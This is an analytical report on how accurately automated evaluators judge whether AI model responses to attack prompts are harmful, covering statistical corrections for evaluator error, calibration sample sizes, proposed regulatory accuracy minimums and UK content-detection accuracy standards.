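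*A Coin Flip for Safety* used human labels to test whether evaluators are more accurate when they agree with each other. For each response, the researchers scored the four evaluators' agreement from 0 (an even split) to 1 (a unanimous verdict). They then compared the average agreement for each behaviour with the evaluators' accuracy and found no reliable relationship. For several behaviours, the evaluators were almost unanimous and mostly wrong. Averaging their scores didn't produce a clear correlation with the human ratings either.

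In another check, the researchers measured each evaluator's accuracy on the responses that the other three had all got wrong. If the errors were independent, each evaluator should have done about as well on these responses as on the rest. But evaluators that were between 50% and 60% accurate overall scored as low as 17% on them. The sample probably exaggerates the effect, because every harmless response in it had already misled StrongREJECT and might well mislead similar software. But an auditor who looks only at flagged responses faces the same problem.

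When evaluators disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and a human reviewer can find out which. But an auditor who sends reviewers only these cases will miss the errors that all the evaluators share. Reviewers also need to check a random sample of the responses on which the evaluators agree, including those they all call harmless.

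## Correcting a measured rate for known evaluator error

An auditor who knows how often an evaluator errs can use simple arithmetic to estimate the true harmful rate from the measured one. But the error rates are themselves estimated from a limited number of human labels, and when harm is rare, a small error in the estimated false positive rate can be larger than the harmful rate itself.

### Running the formula backwards

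The measured rate equals FPR + J × p, where p is the true harmful rate and J is 1 − FPR − FNR. Solving for p gives

estimated true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / J

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

In the earlier example, a defence cut the true harmful rate from 20% to 2%, but the HarmBench classifier measured 32.2% without the defence and 17.6% with it. In Gao's test, the classifier had a false positive rate of 16.0% and a false negative rate of 2.6%, so J is 0.814. The corrected rate for the defended model is (17.6% − 16.0%) / 0.814, or about 2%. The same correction gives about 20% for the undefended model, which recovers the defence's true 90% reduction.

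The correction works even though Gao's responses contained far more harm than the defended model's, but only if the evaluator's error rates are the same on both sets of responses. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, the HarmBench classifier measured a rate of 3.2%. Correcting that with Gao's error rates would give −16%, which is impossible, so the auditor would know that something was wrong. But correcting the defended model's 17.6% with the error rates from *What Counts as Attack Success?* would give roughly 30%, which is 15 times the true rate but looks plausible, so the auditor would have no such warning.

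### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Even if the error rates carry over, the auditor knows them only approximately. With Gao's 326 harmless responses, the 95% confidence interval for the classifier's false positive rate is 16% plus or minus about 4 percentage points. Dividing by J widens that margin to nearly 5 points, so the true rate behind the corrected estimate of 2% could be anywhere from zero to about 7%, and the auditor can't tell whether the model meets a 5% limit.

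A lower J widens the interval further. The table varies only the false negative rate. It holds the true rate at 2%, the false positive rate at 16%, the number of harmless calibration responses at 326 and the assumed test size at 10,000 responses.

| FNR | J | Measured rate | 95% interval for the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.81 | 17.6% | 0% to 7% |
| 24% | 0.60 | 17.2% | 0% to 9% |
| 44% | 0.40 | 16.8% | 0% to 12% |
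| 64% | 0.20 | 16.4% | 0% to 22% |

The measured rate hardly changes from row to row, but with each row, one percentage point of error in it corresponds to more percentage points of true harm. A low false positive rate helps a great deal. JADES, which wrongly flagged 10 of 257 harmless responses in Mu's test, would give an interval of zero to about 4.7% with fewer labels.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, turn the estimate into a full procedure. They write about correct and incorrect answers, but the method is the same for harmful and harmless responses. The tester collects a calibration set, which supplies the error rates, and a separate test set, which can be very large because only the evaluator labels it. The 95% interval is then roughly the corrected rate plus or minus

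1.96 × √[ m(1 − m)/n + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ + p² × FNR(1 − FNR)/n₁ ] / J

where m is the measured rate, n is the number of test responses, p is the corrected rate, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful calibration responses. Running more test responses shrinks only the m(1 − m)/n term. When p is small, the term with n₁ almost vanishes, so nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the false positive rate.

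The exact version adds one right and one wrong verdict to each calibration group and shifts the centre of the interval slightly, which makes it more reliable in small samples. For the defended model, it gives an interval of zero to 6.4%. In simulations with 1,000 test responses and 200 calibration responses, this interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while an interval based on the uncorrected rate almost never did.

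Lee and colleagues also show how to divide the labelling effort. The tester first labels a small pilot sample, for example ten responses of each kind, to get rough error rates. The interval is then close to its shortest when

n₀ / n₁ = (1/m − 1) × √(FPR / FNR)

For the HarmBench classifier and a measured rate of 17.6%, that is about 12 harmless responses for each harmful one. Dividing Gao's 596 labels this way would have narrowed the interval from about ±4.9 points to ±3.8. However, nobody knows whether a response is harmless until someone has labelled it. An auditor could choose from a stock of labelled responses or draw the calibration set at random from a realistic test, where most responses are harmless anyway.

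### One calibration set for two models

Labels are expensive, so testers have a strong reason to measure an evaluator's error rates once and use them for every model. Fiedler examined what happens to comparisons when they do. If the tester applies the same FPR and J to both models, the FPR cancels and the corrected difference becomes

(m₀ − m₁) / J

where m₀ and m₁ are the two measured rates. So if the uncorrected comparison favours the wrong model, the corrected one will too, by a larger margin.

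Suppose two models each have a true harmful rate of 2%, but the evaluator's false positive rate is 16% on the first and 19% on the second. If the auditor measures the error rates on the first model only and uses them to correct both results, the corrected rates will be 2% and 5.6%, and the second model will look nearly three times as harmful as the first.

Fiedler tested this on the exam answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the evaluator and 95% intervals in brackets.

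| | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Corrected, one shared calibration set | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Corrected, a separate set for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |

In maths, the two models were practically tied, but the shared correction put Qwen ahead by nearly nine points, with an interval that excluded a tie. In both subjects, the shared correction's estimate matches the uncorrected difference divided by the evaluator's J on Qwen's answers (0.52 in maths and 0.38 in biology), as the formula predicts.

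An auditor could have anticipated the problem in biology, where J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers. The maths result is more worrying because the usual check would have found nothing clearly wrong. The J values were 0.40 and 0.52, and the interval for their difference included zero. A second evaluator, Gemma 4 31B, had J values of 0.64 and 0.67, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of 5.7 points.

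Using separate calibration sets removed the false confidence, but it required twice as many labels and produced much wider intervals. The biology interval spans more than 100 points, which is too wide to be useful, but it accurately reflects how little information the evaluator provided about Gemma's answers.

### Multiplying by precision

Gao recommends a simpler correction, multiplying the measured rate by the evaluator's precision. The product is the share of all responses that the evaluator correctly flagged, or p × (1 − FNR). This removes false positives but doesn't correct for missed harm, as Gao acknowledges for evaluators with low recall. With Qwen2.5-7B as the evaluator, a model with a true rate of 20% would have a measured rate of 4.2%, and multiplying by precision would lower that to 3.5%.

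Multiplying a measured rate by precision can greatly overstate harm even with the HarmBench classifier, which should suit the method better because it misses little harm. Multiplying the defended model's measured rate of 17.6% by the 83.5% precision from Gao's data gives 14.7%, over seven times the true rate of 2%. Precision depends on the true rate, and at a true rate of 2% it is 11%, which would give 1.9%.

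The auditor can estimate the classifier's precision on the test itself by having people read a random sample of the responses it flagged. If the classifier flagged 1,760 of 10,000 responses and reviewers read 300 of them, they would expect about 33 to be harmful. They would then estimate that the classifier caught harm in 1.9% of all responses, plus or minus 0.6 points. That interval is far narrower than the Rogan–Gladen interval, which used 596 labels. Reviewers would still need to read some unflagged responses to check for harm the classifier missed. If they read 300 and found none, missed harm could still add about 0.8 points to the true rate.

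### Labelling part of the test itself

Prediction-powered inference also relies on labels from the test itself. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues designed it for scientists with many machine predictions but few reliable measurements, such as biologists working with predicted protein structures (*Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2023).

The evaluator first labels all 10,000 responses and flags 17.6% as harmful. The auditor then picks 600 at random for people to label. About 12 will be harmful, and the evaluator will probably catch all 12 but wrongly flag about 94 of the other 588. On this sample it therefore overstates the harmful rate by 94/600, or 15.7 percentage points. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this average error the "rectifier". Subtracting it from 17.6% leaves an estimate of 1.9%.

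Prediction-powered inference needs no separate error rates and makes no assumption about how the evaluator errs, but the labelled responses must come from the same mix as the unlabelled ones. In Gao's set, false positives outnumbered false negatives by 45 in 596, so the rectifier would be 7.6 points and the corrected rate 10%. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the method gave biased results when the calibration set and the test had different shares of correct answers, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased. Reviewers also can't use the standard formula if they change the sampling as they go. Most methods of this kind assume a sampling scheme that doesn't depend on earlier results, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

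The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √[ variance of (verdict − label) / 600 + variance of verdicts / 10,000 ]

which is about 3.0 points here. But the auditor could have ignored the evaluator, counted 12 harmful responses in 600, and reported 2% plus or minus 1.1 points. The basic method makes the estimate worse in this case, because the classifier's many false positives add more random variation than its verdicts remove.

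A later version called PPI++ fixes this by weighting the verdicts to minimize the uncertainty. The best weight here is about a tenth, which narrows the interval only from ±1.12 points to ±1.07, so almost all the precision comes from the labels.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no other unbiased method can do better with the same random labels and any number of additional verdicts. At best, the verdicts make each human label worth

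1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and human labels. The table applies this to two evaluators, using their error rates from Gao's and Mu's tests.

| Evaluator | True rate 2% | True rate 5% | True rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| JADES | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.7 |

So the evaluator saves the fewest labels on the safest models, where an auditor checking a low limit needs the most.

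Dorner and colleagues' better-known result is a simpler limit that follows from this formula. If the evaluator's rate of agreement with the human labels is no higher than the tested model's score, ρ² can't exceed one half, and the evaluator can at most double the value of each label. They had in mind new models that are more capable than the evaluator. In a safety test, though, the model's score is its share of harmless responses, so the limit applies whenever the evaluator's error rate is at least as high as the model's rate of harmful responses (provided the evaluator is right at least half the time). A very safe model can meet that condition without being capable. If 2% of a model's responses are truly harmful, an evaluator would have to be more than 98% accurate to escape the limit.

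In the experiments on exam questions and chatbot answers, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B.

The proof covers labels drawn uniformly at random. An auditor can do better by labeling a larger share of flagged responses than of unflagged ones, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. With the HarmBench classifier and a true rate of 2%, 600 labels split equally between the two groups would estimate the rate about as precisely as 1,700 random labels. The gain would be smaller for an evaluator that missed more harmful responses.

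For comparing models, PPI++ did better than the Rogan–Gladen estimate in Fiedler's tests, though it needs separate labels for each model. In maths it estimated the difference at −0.9 points, with an interval from −8.4 to +5.9, which correctly left the near-tie undecided. In biology it ranked the models correctly but estimated a lead of 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, which the interval (5.9 to 23.7) did not include.

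### Variation between evaluators and prompts

All these intervals describe one evaluator with one rubric and one set of settings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured how much verdicts vary when those choices change. Three language models labelled 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a public safety benchmark. Each model labelled every response eight times under each combination of five rubric versions and three temperatures (a setting that controls randomness), producing 50,760 verdicts.

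Disagreement among the evaluators about which particular responses were unsafe was the largest source of variation, at 44% of the total. The wording of the rubric and the temperature each contributed less than 5%. Using one evaluator instead of three would raise the variance of the result by 106%, while doubling the number of responses would lower it by 39%. The evaluators agreed on most responses and disagreed on a few borderline ones, often over whether a refusal was adequate. The 44% figure depends on the statistical model and rises to 87% under a different one. Messing also warns that the expected gains don't apply to tests with other shares of harmful responses.

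Ordinary confidence intervals leave out the variation between evaluators. In the safety test, an ordinary 95% interval contained the right value only 80% of the time, compared with 93% for an interval that included this variation. Collecting more responses makes the problem worse, because the interval narrows while the differences between evaluators stay the same size.

This part of the study had no human labels, so it shows how much evaluators differ, not how wrong they are. An auditor who calibrates one evaluator against human labels avoids much of this problem, because the measured error rates reflect that evaluator's peculiarities. But the calibration applies only to that version of the evaluator and that rubric. If the developer updates the evaluator or the auditor rewrites the rubric, someone has to run the calibration set through the new version. This needs no new human labels as long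 as the definition of harm stays the same.

Companies can also pick a favourable result through their choice of evaluator. Messing simulated a developer who tries ten configurations on a rating task and reports the best score. Averaging over three evaluators cut the expected gain by 30%, and adding five versions of the prompt cut it by 46%. A regulator could remove most of that freedom more easily by specifying the evaluator and rubric before the test.

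### When correction can rescue a poor evaluator

Correction can't help if J is zero, however many calibration labels the auditor has. If J is above zero, even a quite inaccurate evaluator can be useful, provided that its error rates are stable and the auditor knows them precisely enough.

If the evaluator's error rates vary by subject or style, the auditor may be able to correct each group of responses separately. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers an estimator that lets the error rates differ between groups. However, it can estimate a group's error rates only from labelled responses in that group.

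Since the auditor has to pay for human labels anyway, correction must also compete with using those labels to estimate the harmful rate directly. Lee and colleagues worked out when correction gives the smaller variance, assuming unlimited free verdicts and a large number of labels. It does if

p(1 − p) × J² > (1 − p) × FPR(1 − FPR) + p × FNR(1 − FNR)

With Gao's error rates, the HarmBench classifier meets this condition only when the true harmful rate is between about 21% and 95%. JADES meets it between about 5% and 90%. At a true rate of 2%, an evaluator with a false negative rate of 10% would need a false positive rate below about 1.4% to meet it. Correcting the HarmBench classifier's measured rate would take about 7,500 labels on harmless calibration responses to match the precision of 750 labels on the test's own responses.

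Lee and colleagues tested seven language models on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers. None met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier set of comparisons, even the smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it. These tests concerned the quality of answers rather than harm, but they suggest that correction will become worthwhile more often as evaluators improve.

Correction is therefore most useful for attacks that often succeed or for comparing an undefended model with a well-defended one, and least useful for certifying a safe model. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Rogan–Gladen idea to certification by converting the limit instead of the measured rate. With the HarmBench classifier, a true limit of 5% corresponds to a measured rate of 20.0%. The auditor then subtracts a margin for uncertainty, so that a model at the limit has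 only about a 5% chance of passing. With Gao's calibration set the margin is 3.2 points, so a model passes if its measured rate is below 16.8%. The defended model has a measured rate of 17.6% and fails, although its true rate is only 2%. It would almost certainly have passed if people had instead labelled a random sample of 596 of its own responses.

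## How to set a minimum accuracy for a regulatory decision

The minimum accuracy for an evaluator should depend on what the auditor wants to decide. With the error rates from Gao's test, an auditor can use the HarmBench classifier to show that a defence has cut a model's rate of harmful responses from 20% to 2%, but not that the defended model meets a 5% limit. Most minimums proposed so far are fixed numbers instead.

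### Three sets of fixed numbers

Failure-First, the small research project whose phrase matcher hid the effect of a defence, makes the most specific proposal. It would require an evaluator for regulatory use to reach 85% accuracy and a kappa of 0.60 on at least 100 calibration responses. The minimums would be 70% accuracy, a kappa of 0.40 and 50 responses for published benchmarks, and 50%, 0.20 and 30 for research.

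The evidence behind these numbers is thin. The 70% is roughly the accuracy of the best small evaluator in the project's pipeline, measured on 20 responses. If that evaluator got 14 of the 20 right, its true accuracy could be from 48% to 85%. The project deliberately set the regulatory minimum above anything its own evaluators had reached. It took the kappa values from a conventional scale on which 0.60 marks "substantial" agreement. According to the page, an AI agent wrote the proposal, and people should review it before it informs policy.

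*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) proposes limits for language models that grade medical text. An evaluator's scores should vary by less than 5% when the tester reorders the material or changes the scoring scale, and their correlation with text length should be below 0.2. An evaluator that gave everything the same score would meet the 5% limit. The paper also proposes limiting the chance that a system of several evaluators makes an error to 30% for research and teaching, 10% for work that a clinician checks, and 5% where the output may directly affect a patient's care.

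The 30% figure comes from a study in which panels of physicians disagreed with each other about 27% of the time. The 10% and 5% figures are stricter versions of it. They are very demanding, because three independent evaluators working in sequence would each need an error rate below 1.7% to keep their combined error rate under 5%. Li and colleagues call all three figures starting points that still need testing on clinical tasks.

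AWS's *The state of AI for security* uses a more useful kind of rule, which sets a separate limit for each type of error. Its "minimum bar for production use" for models that look for vulnerabilities in code is a false positive rate (FPR) and a false negative rate (FNR) both below 10%, but it doesn't explain why it chose 10%. AWS tested 12 models with two prompts each, and none of the 24 combinations met both limits. With one of the prompts, Claude Opus 5 had an FNR of 5.2%, well within the limit, but wrongly flagged 41.5% of the safe code. The test was unusually hard because its developers had removed any sample that models easily got right, so the same models would probably do better on ordinary code.

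Even an evaluator that met the AWS minimum would be inaccurate on a fairly safe model. With both error rates at 10% and a true harmful rate of 1%, it would measure a rate of 10.8%, and only one in 12 of its flags would be correct.

### What the 85% rule lets through

An evaluator that calls everything harmless passes Failure-First's accuracy minimum if no more than 15% of the calibration responses are harmful. Its kappa is zero, so it fails the kappa minimum. But an evaluator can meet both minimums and still miss many harmful responses. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, the HarmBench classifier was 97% accurate on 1,040 responses, and its kappa works out at 0.65. It passes all three regulatory minimums, although it missed 21 of the 48 harmful responses.

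The result also depends on the share of responses that are harmful. With Gao's error rates, the same classifier passes easily when 45% of responses are harmful but fails both minimums when 2% are.

Failure-First partly addresses this. Its protocol calls for a calibration sample spread across the verdict categories and for separate precision and recall figures for each category, but it sets no minimum for those figures. If half the sample is harmful, an 85% accuracy minimum limits the sum of FPR and FNR to 30 percentage points. This is an improvement, but an evaluator with no misses and an FPR of 30% would still qualify, and any model's measured harmful rate would then be expected to be at least 30%.

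The sample is also small. An evaluator that gets 85 of 100 responses right could have a true accuracy from 77% to 91%. To be reasonably sure that its true accuracy is at least 85%, an auditor would need at least 92 correct verdicts out of 100.

### Working back from the decision

Consider certification first, with no correction for evaluator error. False positives can only add to the measured rate, so it is at least (1 − FNR) times the true rate. Turned round, this gives

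true rate ≤ measured rate / (1 − FNR)

An auditor who can trust an upper limit on the evaluator's false negative rate can use the measured rate of harmful responses to calculate an upper limit on the true rate, apart from sampling error, without knowing the false positive rate. For example, if the evaluator misses at most 10% of harmful responses and the measured rate is 0.9%, the true rate is at most 1%.

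The evaluator's false positive rate (FPR) determines whether a safe model can pass, because it sets a floor under the measured rate of harmful responses. The FPR has to be well below the regulatory limit, since even a good model will produce a few harmful responses and sampling error can push the measured rate higher.

Comparing two models allows for far more false positives. The auditor chooses the smallest difference worth detecting and the number of responses to test, and the sample-size formula for such comparisons then gives the highest tolerable FPR. The table assumes an FNR of 10% and an auditor who wants an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 4% from one of 2%.

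| Responses per model | Highest tolerable FPR | J at that FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.5% | 0.89 |
| 5,000 | 7% | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 15% | 0.75 |

Automated verdicts cost little, so a larger test can make up for a mediocre evaluator, but not for error rates that differ between the two models. In the middle row, the measured difference is about 1.7 percentage points, and it would vanish if the evaluator's false positive rate were that much higher on the safer model. Showing that two false positive rates near 7% are equal to within a point would take human labels on about 5,000 harmless responses from each model. Comparing the models directly, without the evaluator, would take accurate human labels on only 1,100 responses from each.

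An auditor who uses an evaluator to flag responses for review has to decide how much extra reading is justified to catch one more harmful response. Suppose 200 of 10,000 responses are harmful. At the error rates from Gao's and Mu's tests, the HarmBench classifier would miss about 5 of them and flag 1,758 responses, while JADES would miss about 16 and flag 565. Choosing the HarmBench classifier means reading roughly 1,200 more responses to find 11 more harmful ones. At a minute per response, that is just under two hours for each additional harmful response found. Whether that is justified depends on the severity of the harm: it obviously is for instructions to make a nerve agent, and probably isn't for a rude poem.

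### What it costs to prove an error rate

Suppose an evaluator labels n harmless responses and produces no false positives. If its true false positive rate (FPR) were f, the probability of this result would be (1 − f)ⁿ. Once that probability falls below 5%, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the FPR is below f. This takes about 3/f responses, or more if the evaluator produces any false positives.

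| Claim about the FPR | Harmless responses needed with no false positives | With one | With two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

The same numbers apply to the FNR, counting misses on harmful responses instead of false positives on harmless ones. Failure-First's 100 responses are therefore too few to support a strict requirement. If 50 of them are harmless, finding no false positives only shows that the FPR is below about 6%.

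These are also the smallest samples that could work, and a good evaluator will often fail on them. An evaluator with a true FPR of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of producing no false positives on 299 harmless responses. For an 80% chance of showing that its FPR is below 1%, the auditor should plan for about 1,900 harmless responses. The calculation also assumes independent errors, so 300 variations on ten refusals provide much less evidence than 300 unrelated responses.

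Misses are harder to measure because harmful responses are scarce. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. If 2% of responses are harmful, people would have to label about 2,950 responses to find 59 harmful ones. Using harmful responses from less safe models would reduce the labelling, but those responses may be easier or harder for the evaluator to detect.

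### A 1% limit from start to finish

Suppose a company promises that no more than 1% of its model's responses to a set of attack prompts will be harmful, and an auditor collects 10,000 responses to check. The auditor wants a model with a true harmful response rate of 1% to have at most a 5% chance of passing, and a model with a true rate of 0.5% to have at least an 80% chance of passing.

The auditor first requires a false negative rate of at most 10%. A model at the limit produces about 100 harmful responses, so the evaluator should flag at least 90 responses on average, even if it never raises a false alarm. By chance, it would flag 74 or fewer slightly less than 5% of the time, so a model passes if it gets at most 74 flags.

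A model with a true rate of 0.5% produces about 50 harmful responses in 10,000, and the evaluator may flag all of them. For the total to stay within 74 flags four times out of five, the average number of flags has to be about 68 or less. That average can include about 18 false positives among the 9,950 harmless responses, so the FPR can't be higher than about 0.18%.

Proving an FPR that low would take about 1,700 harmless calibration responses without a single false positive. An evaluator with a true FPR of 0.1%, which would be good enough, would pass this test less than one time in five. Proving that the FNR is below 10% takes 29 harmful responses with no misses. If the evaluator's true FNR is 5%, the auditor needs about 200 harmful responses for a good chance of proving it.

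None of the evaluators discussed so far has been shown to meet both requirements. The table gives the number of flags to expect from a model with a true rate of 0.5%, and how long one person would take to read them at a minute each.

| Evaluator | FPR | FNR | Expected flags | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just meets both requirements | 0.18% | 10% | 63 | 1 hour |
| *AI Security Leaderboard* panel | 2.3% | 23.6% | 267 | 4 hours |
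| JADES | 3.9% | 8.2% | 433 | 7 hours |
| AWS minimum | 10% | 10% | 1,040 | 17 hours |
| HarmBench classifier | 16.0% | 2.6% | 1,636 | 27 hours |

But the auditor could read the flagged responses and count only those that are actually harmful. The pass mark would still be 74, and the FPR would affect only the reading time. With JADES, the auditor would expect to confirm about 46 harmful responses, so the model would pass comfortably after a day's reading. Without an evaluator, people would need to label about 1,900 random responses to have the same 80% chance of passing this model.

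This saving depends entirely on the FNR. JADES missed 6 of 73 harmful responses in Mu's test, so its true FNR could be as high as 16%. The HarmBench classifier missed only 7 of 270 in Gao's test, but *What Counts as Attack Success?* found an FNR of 44%. At that FNR, a model with a true rate of 1.2% would average about 67 confirmed flags and would usually pass.

A cautious auditor would therefore check the model's own responses for missed harm. If people read 1,000 random responses that JADES had labelled harmless and found nothing harmful, the auditor could combine that result with the 46 confirmed flags and conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.97%, so the model would narrowly meet the 1% limit. But by then people would have read more than 1,400 responses, and labelling a random sample of that size would have been at least as likely to settle the question. So at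 this limit, the evaluator saves a lot of work only if the auditor already has good reason to trust its FNR on this kind of response.

### Guard bands and inconclusive results

Laboratories that test physical products also have to decide whether a product meets a limit when the measurement is uncertain. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires them to document the decision rule they use when they declare a product within or outside a limit, meaning how they account for measurement uncertainty. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation publishes guidance on these rules in ILAC-G8. A common rule uses a guard band, a margin between the limit and the pass mark. If the limit for a contaminant is 90 milligrams per kilogram and the measurement is uncertain by 5 either way, the laboratory passes the product only if it measures 85 or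 below.

A laboratory can also use a rule with results between pass and fail. In the simplest version, a product passes if the whole uncertainty interval is below the limit and fails if the whole interval is above it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

Feng and colleagues' procedure for certifying language models works much like a guard band, because it lowers the pass mark to allow for uncertainty about the evaluator. With the HarmBench classifier, Gao's calibration data and 10,000 test responses, a limit of 1% harmful responses corresponds to a measured rate of 16.8%. A margin of 3.4 points lowers the pass mark to 13.4%. A completely harmless model would measure about 16%, so no model could pass.

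This procedure has only two outcomes, so it would refuse to certify a harmless model and a terrible one alike. Adding an equal margin above the limit would separate them, because a model would then fail only if its measured rate were above 20.1%, which corresponds to a true rate of about 5%. Most models below that would get an inconclusive result. If nearly every decent model were inconclusive, the regulator would learn that the evaluator is too weak for the limit, whereas a string of failures would look like a problem with the models. More test responses wouldn't help much, because even with an unlimited number, the auditor would need over 5,000 harmless calibration responses before a harmless model had a 50% chance of passing.

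The rule also has to cover inconclusive results. If a developer is applying for a certificate, it seems fair to withhold it until there is better evidence. If a regulator wants to fine a developer, the burden of proof is on the regulator, and the whole interval should be above the limit. Retests need a rule too, because a model at the limit with a 5% chance of passing each test has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five tries.

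An evaluator can also return "inconclusive" for a single response. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a method for language models that judge whether answers are correct. The evaluator gives a verdict only when its uncertainty is below a threshold. The researchers use human-labelled examples to set the threshold so that, with high confidence, the error rate among verdicts stays below a chosen level. For safety tests, that guarantee has the same weakness as accuracy, because an evaluator that confidently calls everything harmless can meet it when harm is rare. The auditor would need a separate guarantee for harmful responses, and people would have to read all responses marked inconclusive.

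### As good as the people it replaces?

Another standard sets no error limits and requires only that the evaluator be at least as good as the human scorers it would replace. This is appealing because people make mistakes too, and it seems unreasonable to reject software for errors that a regulator would accept from a person.

There is some evidence that language models already meet this standard. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, compared GPT-4.1 with people who had no special expertise, using expert grades as the reference. Three people graded school essays and another three graded answers to biology questions. GPT-4.1's average error was 3 percentage points lower than theirs on the essays, with no significant difference on the biology answers. The study estimates that the model cost less than a thousandth as much as the human graders.

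The study describes its human part as a small, preliminary pilot, which didn't include safety. The study also tested GPT-4.1 on the HarmBench responses, where its average error was 9.8% of the scale, but non-experts didn't grade those responses. An average error also doesn't distinguish false positives from false negatives. For a test about biological weapons, a regulator would presumably want to know whether the software can replace experts.

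Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the standard into a statistical test. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The tester sets one person aside and checks, item by item, whether the model or that person agrees better with the others. The model gets a small allowance because it is cheaper. The tester repeats this for each person and accepts the model if, with the allowance included, it beats at least half of them by a statistically significant margin. Calderon and colleagues say that high-stakes uses may need a stricter threshold than half.

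The basic version can fail badly when harm is rare. Suppose three people agree on all 100 responses and label two of them harmful, and the model labels everything harmless. The model agrees with the people on 98 responses and disagrees with them on two. With an allowance of 10 percentage points, it passes against all three people, although it missed both harmful responses. The paper's appendix has a modified version for unbalanced labels, and a regulator would need something like it.

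A successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), corrects for chance agreement. It takes three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if the tester can be confident that the replacement raises disagreement by no more than 10%. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. No model passed on a dataset about hate speech, one of the datasets closest to safety grading.

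The new test seems to measure what it should. On one dataset, of labelled photographs with known correct answers, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But Omar and colleagues warn that a pass means little when people barely agree with each other, because even random labels can then pass. No test of this kind can detect a bias that people and software share. For example, if a refusal at the start of a response misleads both, the evaluator will look like a good replacement for people.

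Matching one human annotator is also a lower standard than it sounds, because careful studies rarely rely on just one. If three annotators each have an FPR of 5% and make independent errors, their majority label has an FPR of only 0.7%. An evaluator with the same FPR as one annotator would then raise about seven times as many false alarms as the panel. Real annotators share some errors, so the gap would be smaller, but running the same model three times and taking the majority label wouldn't close it.

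I think the human-scorer standard makes most sense when the disputed question is one of judgement, such as whether a refusal was clear enough, because human judgement is the best reference available. It isn't enough for a numerical limit. An evaluator with a false positive rate of 5% can't certify that a model meets a 1% limit, even if human scorers do no better.

### If no evaluator qualifies

Strict minimums could leave regulators with no usable evaluator. Failure-First acknowledges that no automated evaluator now in use meets the highest level it proposes, which also requires independence and an accredited laboratory. AWS found no model that met its 10% limits, and the 1% case above needs an FPR several times lower than the best reported so far. A regulator who required such accuracy might end up with fewer tests, or with small tests scored by hand, which could miss rare but serious failures.

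Failure-First argues that the standard shouldn't be lowered just because current evaluators fail it, and that laboratories could meet it by having people review contested verdicts. Keeping the standard is right for certification, because an evaluator that can't distinguish a safe model from one over the limit isn't useful, even if nothing better exists. The proposal for human review is weaker, because evaluators often agree on the same wrong verdict, and nobody would contest it.

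The objection is much weaker if the minimum applies to the whole procedure, including human review, and not to the software alone. On its own, JADES falls far short of the accuracy needed to certify a model at a 1% limit, but it can contribute to a sound decision at that limit if people read the responses it flags and a sample of those it passes. It is already accurate enough to compare two models with true rates of 4% and 2% without human review, provided its errors are about equally common on both. The same minimum should also cover tests that people score by hand, because annotators make errors too, and a rule limited to software would leave those errors unchecked.

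## Accuracy standards in existing law and official guidance

The UK has minimum standards of accuracy for software that detects terrorism content and child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content. They are probably the closest legal precedent for a rule on AI safety evaluators. The government published them on 4 September as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026). Ofcom, the online safety regulator, had drafted them in *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), published on 8 May. The Secretary of State could change the draft before approving it, so the final standards may differ in detail.

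The draft sets no maximum rate for false positives or false negatives. It grades the evidence developers have about their software, so a tool with a high but carefully measured error rate could score better than a more accurate tool whose developer tested it poorly.

### What the UK standards are for

The software classifies what people post, send or search for, and doesn't test AI models. Some of it compares images with hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known illegal images, and some uses trained classifiers. Both kinds can flag legal content or miss illegal content, just as an evaluator can mislabel a model's response.

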